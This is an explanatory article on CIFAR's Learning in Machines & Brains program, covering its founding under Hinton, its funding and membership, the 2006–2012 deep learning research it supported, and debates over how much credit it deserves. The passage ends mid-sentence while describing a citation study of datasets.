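# Learning in Machines and Brains: CIFAR's research program and the revival of deep learning

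## The program's origins, money and members

Learning in Machines & Brains is a network of a few dozen scientists who study how brains and computers learn. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit in Toronto, has run it since 2004. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, founded it under the name Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP) and led it for about a decade. Two early members, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University, then directed it together. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

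The program has no laboratory, and its members work at their own universities and companies and meet a few times a year. CIFAR has spent roughly $1 million a year directly on the program. (Sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) Most of the effort goes into bringing people together. In 2004, those people shared an interest in neural networks, which were then unfashionable.

### Neural networks and their fall from favor

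A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. For one common type, the rectified linear unit, the output is

$$y = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

where the *x* values are the inputs, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is a constant. The unit outputs zero until the sum turns positive. The first layer takes raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives an answer, such as "cat". Training a network means finding weights that make the answers right.

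There is an obvious way to do this, which a set of slides from the University of Toronto describes and dismisses as inefficient. Measure how well the network does on some examples, change one weight slightly, measure again, and keep the change if it helped. A network with a million weights would need a million such trials to adjust each weight once. Backpropagation gets the same information from a single calculation. It compares the output with the correct answer and works backward from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error *E* would change if each weight changed a little. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

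$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Depth is useful because later layers can build on what earlier ones detect (edges first, then shapes, then faces), so nobody has to design those features by hand.

Hinton was one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation. Neural networks came close to the mainstream in the 1980s but then lost ground. University of Toronto Magazine attributes this to the computers of the time, which were too slow to process the amount of data the networks needed.

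By the early 2000s many researchers preferred a rival method, the support vector machine. It uses a fixed recipe to turn each training image into a feature, then learns only which features to use and how heavily to weight them. Because so little is left to learn, training is guaranteed to find the best available solution. Backpropagation in a deep network has no such guarantee, and training can end at weights that are better only than similar ones. Hinton (2006) acknowledged the appeal of the guarantee but called support vector machines "the current version of denial". Hinton argued that a single layer of feature detectors could not efficiently solve a task like recognizing three-dimensional objects. Few people in the field shared that view when NCAP began.

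### From the first AI program to NCAP

CIFAR was already two decades old by then. The Economist's *The founding of Maple Valley* (2017) recounts that Fraser Mustard, a doctor, launched it in 1982 as a "university without walls", where researchers would work across disciplines and share their best ideas instead of guarding them. Its first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, brought brain science and computing together in 1983, well before Hinton proposed a program of his own. According to CIFAR's timeline of its history, *It's only impossible until it's not*, the planning began with a proposal to combine neuroscience and vision with robotics, and the first senior fellow was a neurologist, William Tatton.

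The same timeline places Hinton in the 1983 cohort, which looks wrong. Hinton was on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for the five years before moving to Toronto, and *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) gives 1987 as the year he became a fellow. Hinton also told CIFAR in an interview, "I came to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". The fellowship left him time for research alongside teaching, and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a federal funding agency, also supported the work.

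Hinton moved to University College London in 1998 to set up a neuroscience unit, returned to Toronto in 2001, and soon afterward proposed a new program to CIFAR. He had to convince Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programs to start. Silverman met about 15 of the prospective members, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, at the Metropolitan Hotel in Vancouver.

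Silverman described the meeting to the Financial Post in January 2016, some twelve years later, when the outcome was well known, so hindsight may have shaped the account. As a physician, Silverman could not judge whether neural networks would work. The reasons Silverman gave were the ambition of the question, the group's willingness to risk their reputations on it, and the way the room fell silent when Hinton talked.

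Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others submitted the formal proposal, and CIFAR approved it in 2004. Fleet worked in computer vision, and vision is a theme throughout the proposal. Sandusky quotes the proposal as saying that the group wanted to find out how the brain "learns and interprets visual information" and then build machines that learn in a similar way. The stated aim of understanding the brain helps to explain who joined.

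### How CIFAR funds a program

NCAP started because a researcher came to CIFAR with an idea. CIFAR has since added a more formal route, an open competition called the Global Call for Ideas. Western News' *Western team named Global Call for Ideas finalist* (2013) reported that the first call, in April 2013, drew 280 letters of interest, from which CIFAR picked seven finalists. The call led to four new programs in 2015.

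A Research Council advises CIFAR's president on which programs to approve or renew, and the board of directors then approves them (ISED, 2017). The council's members hold senior posts in universities and research organizations, and the board's members come from business and the professions as well as research. ISED is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that funds CIFAR and periodically evaluates it.

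Researchers join a program by invitation and keep their jobs at their home institutions. CIFAR gives them three things:

- Each member receives some money for research and for taking part in the network. ISED (2022), the department's next evaluation, gives no sum per fellow.
- The program holds meetings, typically two or three a year, with guests from Canada and abroad. CIFAR arranges and pays for them.
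- Members can apply for catalyst grants of up to $50,000 for risky joint projects, within one program or across several. Between 2016 and 2021 CIFAR awarded 161 of these across all its programs, for a total of $7.7 million. That is nearly $48,000 each, so most grants must have been close to the maximum.

Since 2016, a program has also been able to appoint early-career researchers as Global Scholars for two years. They get $100,000 in research money with few restrictions on how they use it.

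A CIFAR program runs for at least five years. If it passes a review by a panel of outside researchers whom CIFAR selects, it continues for roughly another five. CIFAR renewed this one in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. Many research grants are shorter, lasting two or three years.

Most of the money for members' research comes from sources other than CIFAR. Their salaries come mainly from their employers, and in Canada much of the money for students, staff and equipment comes from three federal granting councils. ISED put the councils' combined budget at $3.6 billion in 2020–21, about 100 times CIFAR's. Of the 58 Canada-based fellows who answered ISED's survey, 51 also had council funding. A typical fellow's laboratory would exist without CIFAR, which adds a modest top-up and regular contact with people in other fields, many of them in other countries.

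CIFAR in turn got 32% of its funding between 2016 and 2021 from the federal government, 27% from private donors and companies, 24% from provinces, 11% from partner organizations, and the rest from investment income. These figures exclude the separate federal funds for Canada's national AI strategy. Some funders have also given money specifically for this program. Brain Canada, which funds brain research, lists it among its completed projects in *Learning in Machines and Brains*. In 2020 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave US$475,000 for research on causality.

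### What the program has cost

The figure that people usually quote for the early years is about $10 million over ten years. It comes from the same Financial Post article as the story of the Vancouver meeting, and it describes what Silverman persuaded CIFAR to commit. For later years there is a better source, an appendix to ISED's 2022 evaluation that breaks down CIFAR's expenses by program:

| Year | The program ($ thousands) | Shared support for all research programs ($ thousands) |
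|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 796 | 3,254 |
| 2017 | 1,035 | 4,287 |
| 2018 | 1,211 | 3,705 |
| 2019 | 1,250 | 3,195 |
| 2020 | 743 | 2,650 |
| 2021 (nine months) | 440 | 2,167 |
| Total | 5,475 | 19,258 |

The appendix doesn't state its units, but they must be thousands of dollars. Its grand total for all research programs is 79,017, which ISED elsewhere gives as 41.9% of CIFAR's expenses, and CIFAR took in about $190 million over the same period. The last column needs to stay separate because ISED does not divide it among the programs. If it were divided in proportion to direct costs, this program's share would be about $1.8 million, bringing its total to around $7.2 million.

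Over the five full years, direct spending averaged just over $1 million a year, almost exactly the yearly average for the first decade based on the newspaper's $10 million figure. The two averages cover different periods, so the match doesn't confirm the early spending, but it does make the newspaper's figure believable. The program's spending dropped in 2020, when CIFAR's spending on its research programs as a whole fell by more than a fifth. The pandemic, which stopped in-person meetings, was probably part of the reason.

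Some retellings put NCAP's funding higher, at $10 million *a year*, which looks like a garbled version of the ten-year total. In 2016 CIFAR spent $13.8 million on all its research programs and their shared support, so $10 million for one program would have left very little for the others. An AI-generated article, gentic.news' *The $50 Million Bet That Sparked the AI Revolution* (2026), says the Canadian government put $50 million into creating CIFAR in 1983. It gives no source, and the official record suggests otherwise. ISED dates its funding of CIFAR from 1987 and counts $119 million over the following thirty years, or about $4 million a year. CIFAR names its first backers as a winery, a charitable foundation, an aerospace company and the government of Ontario.

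### Members and directors

The program's early members included neuroscientists, biologists, physicists, psychologists and electrical engineers as well as computer scientists, according to CIFAR's *Our Story*. The Canadian members included Fleet, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. Members from abroad included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, several of whom later took senior jobs in industry. At the program's 2007 summer school, Hinton and Bengio taught deep networks, while other talks covered biological vision and how people perceive lightness, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007).

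The network later grew to around 40 people. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* counts 38 fellows under Bengio and LeCun, and the same organization's project page counts 41 researchers. Divided among 40 people, $1 million a year is $25,000 each. If the same budget also paid for the meetings, each member had less than that for their own research.

In mid-2026, CIFAR's page for *Learning in Machines & Brains* listed 23 fellows, two directors and five advisers. Nine fellows were listed under Canada, seven under the United States, three under the United Kingdom, and one each under France, the Netherlands, South Africa and Sweden. These labels are approximate, since the fellow listed under Sweden works at the Technical University of Munich and one of the nine listed under Canada appears elsewhere on the page as a researcher in Los Angeles. Seven fellows first joined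 as Global Scholars, including Kyunghyun Cho of New York University and Andrew Saxe of University College London. Other fellows include the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, and Simon Kornblith of the AI company Anthropic. Of the eleven early members named so far, including Hinton and Bengio, six were still on the page as fellows or advisers.

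CIFAR's publications give different years for when Hinton stepped down as director. The biography in CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton* gives 2013, as does Hinton's page at the University of Toronto. CIFAR's impact report for 2024–25 gives 2014, and Sandusky writes that Hinton led the program "for ten years", which fits the later date. Hinton joined Google part-time in 2013, so the handover may have begun that year. Bengio and LeCun were co-directors from 2014.

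The program was renamed at about the same time, most likely at its 2014 renewal, when new directors took over. Both of Hinton's biographies call it Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception up to the end of his directorship, while ISED's March 2017 evaluation calls it Learning in Machines and Brains. The new name dropped "perception" and put machines before brains, though the program's current description gives equal weight to using neuroscience to improve machine learning and using machine learning to understand the brain.

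Bengio and LeCun have since handed over the program's leadership as well. The co-directors in mid-2026 were Konrad Kording, of the University of Pennsylvania, and Timothy Lillicrap, of Google DeepMind. Bengio chaired the advisory committee, LeCun was an adviser, and Hinton held the title of distinguished fellow.

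## The research that brought neural networks back, 2006 to 2012

When NCAP began, researchers had no reliable general method for training a neural network with many layers. Backpropagation could in principle train a network of any depth, but deep networks usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and often did worse. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues remarked in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006) that researchers rarely reported this because it was a negative result.

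They also explained why depth was useful. To decide whether a string of *d* bits contains an odd number of ones, a common type of support vector machine needs on the order of 2<sup>*d*</sup> training examples, or about a million for 20 bits. A network with enough layers needs only a number of units proportional to *d*.

### Why random starting weights failed

Training usually started from small random weights. Most units at the time used the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of this function at each layer, and the slope is never more than 1/4. After five layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal at least a thousandfold, and small weights shrink it further, so the first layers barely learn. Larger weights can offset this, but *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with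 Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) reported that training from large weights typically ended in poor solutions.

Their clearest demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. They generated pictures of curves, each fully determined by six numbers, and built a network to reduce each picture's 784 pixels to six numbers through five intermediate layers. When training started from random weights, the network produced the average of the training images for every curve, even after prolonged training. It reconstructed the curves almost perfectly when it started from better weights.

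### Training one layer at a time

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) introduced the method that produced the better weights. They trained each layer separately to model its own input, then adjusted the whole network together. The first stage is now called unsupervised pretraining because it doesn't need labeled data.

Each layer starts out as part of a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). An RBM has visible units, which hold the data (here, pixels), and hidden units, which act as feature detectors. Every pixel connects to every detector, but there are no connections within a layer. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and every combination of pixels **v** and detectors **h** has an energy:

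$$E(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}) = -\sum_i b_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} v_i h_j w_{ij}$$

The *b* terms are constants that make a unit more or less likely to be on, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight between pixel *i* and detector *j*. The probability of a combination is proportional to e<sup>−*E*</sup>, so combinations with lower energy are more probable. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of other images.

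Doing this exactly is impractical, since 784 pixels and 500 detectors have 2<sup>1284</sup> possible combinations. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton published in 2002, is a cheap approximation:

1. Show the RBM a training image, and turn each detector on with probability σ(*b<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *v<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>*).
2. Run the connections the other way to get a reconstructed image, turning each pixel on with probability σ(*b<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>*).
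3. Set the detectors again, this time from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\right)$$

The angle brackets stand for how often the pixel and the detector are on together, first with real images and then with reconstructions, and ε sets the step size. If a pair is on together for 60% of real images and 40% of reconstructions, and ε is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.02. The changes get smaller as the reconstructions become more like the data. An exact method would repeat steps 2 and 3 until the RBM reached equilibrium, but one round works well enough.

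After training the first RBM, the researchers froze its weights and ran all the images through it. They then trained a second RBM on the activities of the first one's detectors, and so on up the stack. Hinton and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding a layer this way cannot lower a bound on the probability the model assigns to the training data. Contrastive divergence breaks one of those conditions, as they acknowledged, so the proof gives reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee it.

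Their test case was MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The network had about 1.7 million weights, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and ten units for the digit labels, which were used only in training the top layer. Each layer took a few hours to train. After this stage, the network misclassified 2.49% of the 10,000 test images. A slower stage of fine-tuning, which let the upper layers influence the lower ones, reduced the error to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week.

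The best support vector machine on the same task had an error rate of 1.4%, and the best ordinary backpropagation networks had error rates of about 1.5%. The lead over the support vector machine was 15 images out of 10,000, or 0.15 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues treated differences of more than 0.1 percentage points on this test as statistically significant, so the lead was just large enough to qualify.

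The comparison also left out any method that used knowledge of how pixels are arranged. LeCun's convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors all over an image, had already reached an error rate of 0.95% using backpropagation from random weights. Researchers at Microsoft had reached 0.4% with a convolutional network by adding distorted copies of the training digits. Deep networks could already work well on images if their design suited the task, but the new method was more general because it needed no such design.

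The fine-tuning in that first paper did not use backpropagation. Hinton and Salakhutdinov used it on a pretrained network with layers of the same sizes and got an error rate of 1.2%. Their explanation was that pretraining sets most of the weights by modeling the images, which contain far more information than their labels, so the labels are needed only for small adjustments.

### The Montreal and New York versions

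Bengio's group in Montreal wanted to know which parts of the recipe mattered. They replaced each RBM with a small autoencoder, which needs no random sampling, and also tried pretraining each layer on the labels. They compared these versions on MNIST with networks that started from random weights:

| How the network started | Hidden layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| RBM pretraining | 3 | 1.2% |
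| Autoencoder pretraining | 3 | 1.4% |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining on labels | 3 | 2.0% |
| Random weights | 3 | 2.4% |
| Random weights | 1 | 1.9% |

The autoencoders did nearly as well as the RBMs, so the energy function was not essential. Learning from unlabeled data was more important, since pretraining on labels gave a much smaller gain. The bottom two rows show the old problem that extra layers made the network worse without pretraining.

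The evidence for why pretraining led to better features was weaker than the evidence that it did. Bengio and colleagues thought that it mainly made the weights easier to optimize, but every network in the table fitted its training images almost perfectly, whereas failed optimization would normally leave a high training error. They suggested that the top layers were memorizing the digits despite poor features from the layers below. To test this, they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units. Training error without pretraining rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while the pretrained networks stayed at zero. They took this as clear confirmation, though the test error of the deep network without pretraining hardly changed, at 2.2%.

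They also found that unsupervised pretraining can't be relied on when the inputs reveal little about the answer. When predicting returns on cotton futures, a network with unsupervised pretraining had an error rate of 35.8%, and also using the labels during pretraining cut that to 31.4%.

LeCun's group in New York changed more of the method. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006), Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues trained an encoder to turn a small image patch into a code, and a decoder to turn the code back into the patch. For each patch, they first searched for a code that the decoder could rebuild accurately and the encoder could easily predict, then adjusted the encoder and decoder to fit that code. They also forced the code to be sparse, meaning each unit was active only occasionally. When they trained the system on handwritten digits, the units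 became detectors for pen strokes.

They used these detectors to initialize only the first layer of a convolutional network, and the other layers started from random weights. Error on MNIST fell from 0.70% to 0.60%, or from 0.49% to 0.39% when distorted digits were added to the training data. The 0.39% was the lowest error anyone had reported, but it was not statistically different from an earlier result of 0.4%. Pretraining also reduced error less than enlarging the network did. The group had already cut error from 0.95% to 0.70% by using a much wider version of LeCun's older design.

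### How the method spread

Bengio presented the new approach in December 2006 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference held in Vancouver. David Corfield, who attended, worked in Tübingen with researchers who mostly used support vector machines and related methods. Corfield (2006) wrote in *Back from NIPS 2006* that it had looked "as though neural networks had had their day", but that the discovery of a way to train deep ones had revived interest.

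By then the program's members had been discussing these ideas for some time. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists 17 CIFAR workshops between 2004 and April 2012, which Hinton organized or helped to organize. Many were on vision or the brain, with titles such as "Cortical learning mechanisms" and "Inhibitory Interneurons". The December workshops were in Vancouver while NIPS met there, and moved to Spain with the conference in 2011. (The same document records $2.5 million from CIFAR for each of the program's first two five-year terms, half of what the newspaper figure of $10 million would imply.)

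The program also ran a five-day summer school in Toronto every year from 2005 to 2011. The first, in July 2005, had 28 students. Hinton and colleagues had submitted their paper on layer-by-layer training the month before, but the opening lectures listed in *2005 Summer School Lectures*, published by CIAR (as CIFAR was then abbreviated), covered older methods that students would need first. At the 2006 school, Hinton gave a tutorial on learning feature hierarchies, according to CIAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006), and Ranzato and colleagues presented their sparse method. Students could learn both the Toronto and New York approaches that week, months before the New York paper appeared at NIPS.

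In 2007, program members proposed a deep learning workshop for NIPS, but the organizers rejected it. The members held one anyway, with CIFAR's backing. The NIPS notice *Neuro Thursday* lists it as a "satellite meeting" on the afternoon of December 6, just before the official workshops. The reason for the rejection is unclear. A post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, attributed the separate meeting to a surplus of interesting workshops, and a reader asked in reply why the organizers had refused this one. In December 2009, NIPS included a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition, where Hinton spoke.

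### The making of CIFAR-10

Researchers testing these methods on photographs lacked a suitable dataset. MNIST had plenty of examples, but they were all digits, and error rates on it were already near 1%. Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, had only about 50 images in most of its categories. A collection called 80 million tiny images was far larger, but many of its labels were wrong. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman had gathered it automatically by entering 53,464 nouns into search engines, and the labels were just the search terms.

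Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair, decided to use the August 2008 summer school to have people label part of the collection. Hinton chose the categories, and Krizhevsky and Fergus wrote a program that showed images to the summer school students. Each image came with the word used to find it, so the students mostly had to check the images and throw out mistakes. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) tell this story in *How small is big enough?*, based largely on an interview with Fergus.

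The result was CIFAR-10, with 60,000 color images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A companion set, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes of 600 images each. The images are only 32 pixels on a side, which is too small for most practical uses but meant that experiments needed little computing power. The 2012 ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million training images, which entrants commonly shrank to around 256 pixels on a side, still more than a thousand times as much data as CIFAR-10. Researchers could test ideas on the small set first and try only the ones that worked on the large one. Fergus credited the dataset's popularity partly to the fact that "every student can run CIFAR-10 on their laptop".

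Krizhevsky first used the labels to test pretraining, and showed in a 2009 report that learning a layer of features from unlabeled tiny images made a network better at recognizing the labeled ones. CIFAR-10 later became a standard dataset for testing the robustness of image classifiers, including whether changes too small for a person to notice can fool them.

### Speech recognition

The first big practical success was in speech recognition. Recognizers at the time cut a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to score how well each slice matched each speech sound. A second model then found the most likely sequence of sounds. In 2009, two of Hinton's students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, kept the second model and replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network pretrained as a stack of RBMs.

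They tested it on TIMIT, a standard set of sentences read aloud by American speakers, and counted the sounds that the system got wrong, missed or added. The error rate was 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier system in their comparison. The improvement was modest and the test was small, but speech researchers had been working on TIMIT for two decades.

Companies then tried the approach on much larger tasks. Hinton was in close contact with them. His CV lists talks at Microsoft in 2009 and to IBM's speech group in 2010 and 2011, papers written with researchers at both companies, and small gifts from Google for speech research. In 2012, Hinton and ten co-authors from Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google published a review of the results. On one test of recorded telephone conversations, a deep network got 18.5% of words wrong, while a Gaussian mixture system trained on the same 309 hours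 of speech got 27.4% wrong. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to match the network. Google put deep networks into Android's voice search the same year.

The review also showed that pretraining was useful but that deep networks could by then do well without it. On TIMIT, a six-layer network had an error rate of 22.4% with pretraining and 23.4% when it started from random weights. Even without pretraining, it beat the older systems that Mohamed and Dahl had compared theirs with in 2009.

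### AlexNet

The annual ImageNet image-recognition contest made this much more obvious. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them hard to tell apart, such as breeds of dog. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and the top-five error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used features designed by hand, had 26.2%.

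Their network, later known as AlexNet, was a convolutional network in the style of LeCun's, with about 60 million weights in eight layers. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of labeled ImageNet pictures. A single network trained without those extra pictures had an error rate of about 18%, so the extra data doesn't explain the win.

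AlexNet used no unsupervised pretraining. The technique that had revived interest in deep networks was not the one that won the contest. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left it out to keep the experiments simple, and that they still expected it to help. Four things made it unnecessary:

- **Graphics processors.** These chips, built for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. Other groups had already used them for this, and the program held a workshop on them in May 2011. AlexNet trained on two for five to six days.
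- **Labeled data.** Pretraining was most valuable when labels were scarce. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labeled training images, 20 times as many as MNIST.
- **Rectified linear units.** When one of these is on, its slope is exactly 1, so it doesn't shrink the error signal as a logistic unit does. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network of these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with a common older type of unit. Nair and Hinton had proposed them in 2010 as a way to improve RBMs.
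- **Dropout.** During training, this method switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each example. A unit can't rely on particular partners being present, so it has to learn features that are useful in many combinations. This limits memorization, which pretraining had also helped to do.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote in 2006 that deep autoencoders needed fast computers, large datasets and good starting weights. By 2012 computers were so much faster and datasets so much larger that good starting weights mattered less, and rectified linear units made random starting weights work better. Pretraining on unlabeled data later returned in language models (it is the "P" in GPT), but researchers train all the layers of those models at once, without RBMs.

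In November 2012, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever founded DNNresearch and sold its intellectual property to Google the following March. According to Hinton's CV, the group's methods for speech and images quickly became standard in industry. Companies' own published results support this claim for speech.

### Later work by members and their students

Bengio and LeCun started the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2013, which gave deep learning a major conference of its own. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced neural attention for translation. Their network gave more weight to the most relevant source words as it produced each new word, rather than compressing the whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers. Most current language models are based on the transformer, which relies on a form of attention. Cho joined the CIFAR program only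 in 2017, so the program's link to the translation work was through Bengio. Also in 2014, Ian Goodfellow and others in Bengio's laboratory introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reviewed the field in *Nature* in 2015, and CIFAR's page for the program lists the review among its five selected papers. Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville published the textbook *Deep Learning* in 2016.

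## How much of the revival the program can be credited with

Kate Allen reported in the Toronto Star in April 2015 that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun usually get the credit for keeping neural network research alive, and that they tend to give much of that credit to CIFAR (quoted in ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day*, 2015). In CIFAR's short film *CIFAR's Impact* (2025), one of the three recalls that CIFAR "played a key role" while their approach was unpopular. Farrow reports in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (2019) that Hinton had earlier called the program "crucial" because it put the best people in contact with each other.

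CIFAR's claims about its own role vary. When Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, CIFAR's president, Alan Bernstein, took pride in "having played a part in their accomplishments". In a later CIFAR profile of Hinton in *Reach 2025*, Do (2025) goes further and credits CIFAR with foreseeing AI's potential.

All of these people have reasons to credit the program generously. The researchers benefited from CIFAR's support, and CIFAR raises money partly by telling this story. Their claim also combines three claims for which the evidence is quite different: that the program paid for the research, that it held a scattered community together, and that deep learning would have come later without it.

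### Paying for the research

The program spent about $25,000 per member per year, including meetings, which paid for only a small part of the research. Universities were paying the members' salaries, so CIFAR can't literally have been "pretty much the only organization" backing neural networks at the time, as the Financial Post article about the Vancouver meeting described it. Souza and colleagues think CIFAR was important, but they describe its funding for meetings and summer schools as "not in a significant amount".

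Small sums can still matter if they pay for things other funders won't. ISED asked members of all CIFAR's programs what would have happened without CIFAR's money. About 24% said their research would not have taken place. Another 63% said it might have, but its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. CIFAR may also have helped them raise money elsewhere, since 69% said their involvement with CIFAR had a moderate or major influence on getting other funding.

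The 24% probably refers to particular projects rather than whole laboratories, since nearly nine in ten of the respondents based in Canada also had federal grants. The figure also calls for caution because the respondents were beneficiaries, only 30% of the people surveyed replied, and the department running the survey funds CIFAR. The survey covered people who took part between 2016 and 2021, when deep learning was already famous and well funded, so it's weak evidence about a small group of neural network researchers in 2006.

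ISED chose this program for one of its five case studies. But the only interviews for those studies were with managers at Canada's three national AI institutes, so the case study on this program relied on documents and administrative data.

### Holding a community together

The evidence is better for the second claim. Silverman, the physician who recommended the program, told Souza and colleagues that the prospective members "didn't have anybody to talk to in their own departments". Bengio, quoted in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, recalled having to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared conferences would reject their papers. Regular meetings with sympathetic experts would have helped people in that position, and a CIFAR fellowship gave them some standing.

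Souza and colleagues relate this to a sociological theory by Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, which compares new scientific movements to political ones. A group that challenges the prevailing view needs jobs for its members, places to meet and ways to recruit. CIFAR's fellowships, workshops and summer schools helped with all three. The network also spread new tools, such as the CIFAR-10 dataset. Bengio's group in Montreal knew about the dataset before its release because Hinton was talking about it, and Bengio's students soon began using it.

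The program didn't create this group, though. By Silverman's account, the researchers had come together informally before they approached CIFAR. Neural networks also had other supporters. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, a veteran of the field, evidently Stephen Grossberg, describes setting up a research center, an international society, a journal and several conferences for neural networks. The field would probably have survived without CIFAR, but the program sustained one group within it, which was committed to networks with many layers and whose members later won the ImageNet contest.

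### Who invented what

Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, sees the closeness of that group as a fault. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* attacked the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, calling them "three CIFAR-funded collaborators" who "heavily cite each other" and overlook earlier work. ("Deep learning conspiracy" was the three's own joking name for themselves.)

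Schmidhuber (2022) disputed the reasons given for the 2018 Turing Award in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*. He listed earlier work, including Shun-ichi Amari's training of deep networks by gradient descent in 1967, and Kunihiko Fukushima's rectified linear units in 1969 and convolutional architecture in 1979.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics drew a harsher attack. Hinton shared it with John Hopfield "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial ..." (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*). In a reply to Bradford's announcement, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". Part of the complaint is about the program's best-known result, the 2006 method of training a network one layer at a time. Schmidhuber points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained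 deep networks layer by layer in Ukraine in 1965, and that Ivakhnenko described a network with eight layers in 1971. Schmidhuber also says that unsupervised pretraining of deep networks dates from 1991, citing his own work.

The Ukrainian method was a precedent for the 2006 one, but it fitted each layer to known answers. Hinton's group trained each layer on unlabeled data, which worked much better in the Montreal experiments. The 1991 work is a closer precedent for learning from unlabeled data.

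Hinton has rarely answered Schmidhuber in public, but did so in April 2020, after Schmidhuber criticized the citation for Hinton's Honda Prize. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," Hinton wrote in the reply, reproduced in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). He said that David Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that their first publication didn't cite those earlier inventors because he and Rumelhart didn't know the history. He claimed credit for showing clearly that backpropagation could learn useful internal representations, which he said made it popular. The reply doesn't address the complaint about pretraining. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh in an interview that Boltzmann machines, which featured in the Nobel award, were "a great idea that never worked that well".

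These disputes matter less for CIFAR than for the prizewinners. Schmidhuber accepts that people who popularize a method deserve credit for that, and the case for crediting the program is mostly that it popularized deep learning. Even if the main ideas were decades old by 2006, their age doesn't explain why so few people were using them or what changed their minds.

### Whether deep learning would have come later

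CIFAR-10 is the best evidence that the program sped up the revival. Fergus, who helped make the dataset, told Souza and colleagues that AlexNet might not have happened without it, since going straight to the much larger ImageNet would have been very difficult. Bengio said that work on CIFAR-10 revealed tricks for training deeper networks, and that Krizhevsky then applied these tricks to ImageNet.

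Souza and colleagues also tested the dataset's influence statistically. They took 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that named a labeled dataset in their title, abstract or keywords, and compared how often other papers and patents cited them. Their model adjusts for the number of authors and references, company involvement, field, year and several other features. In simplified form it is

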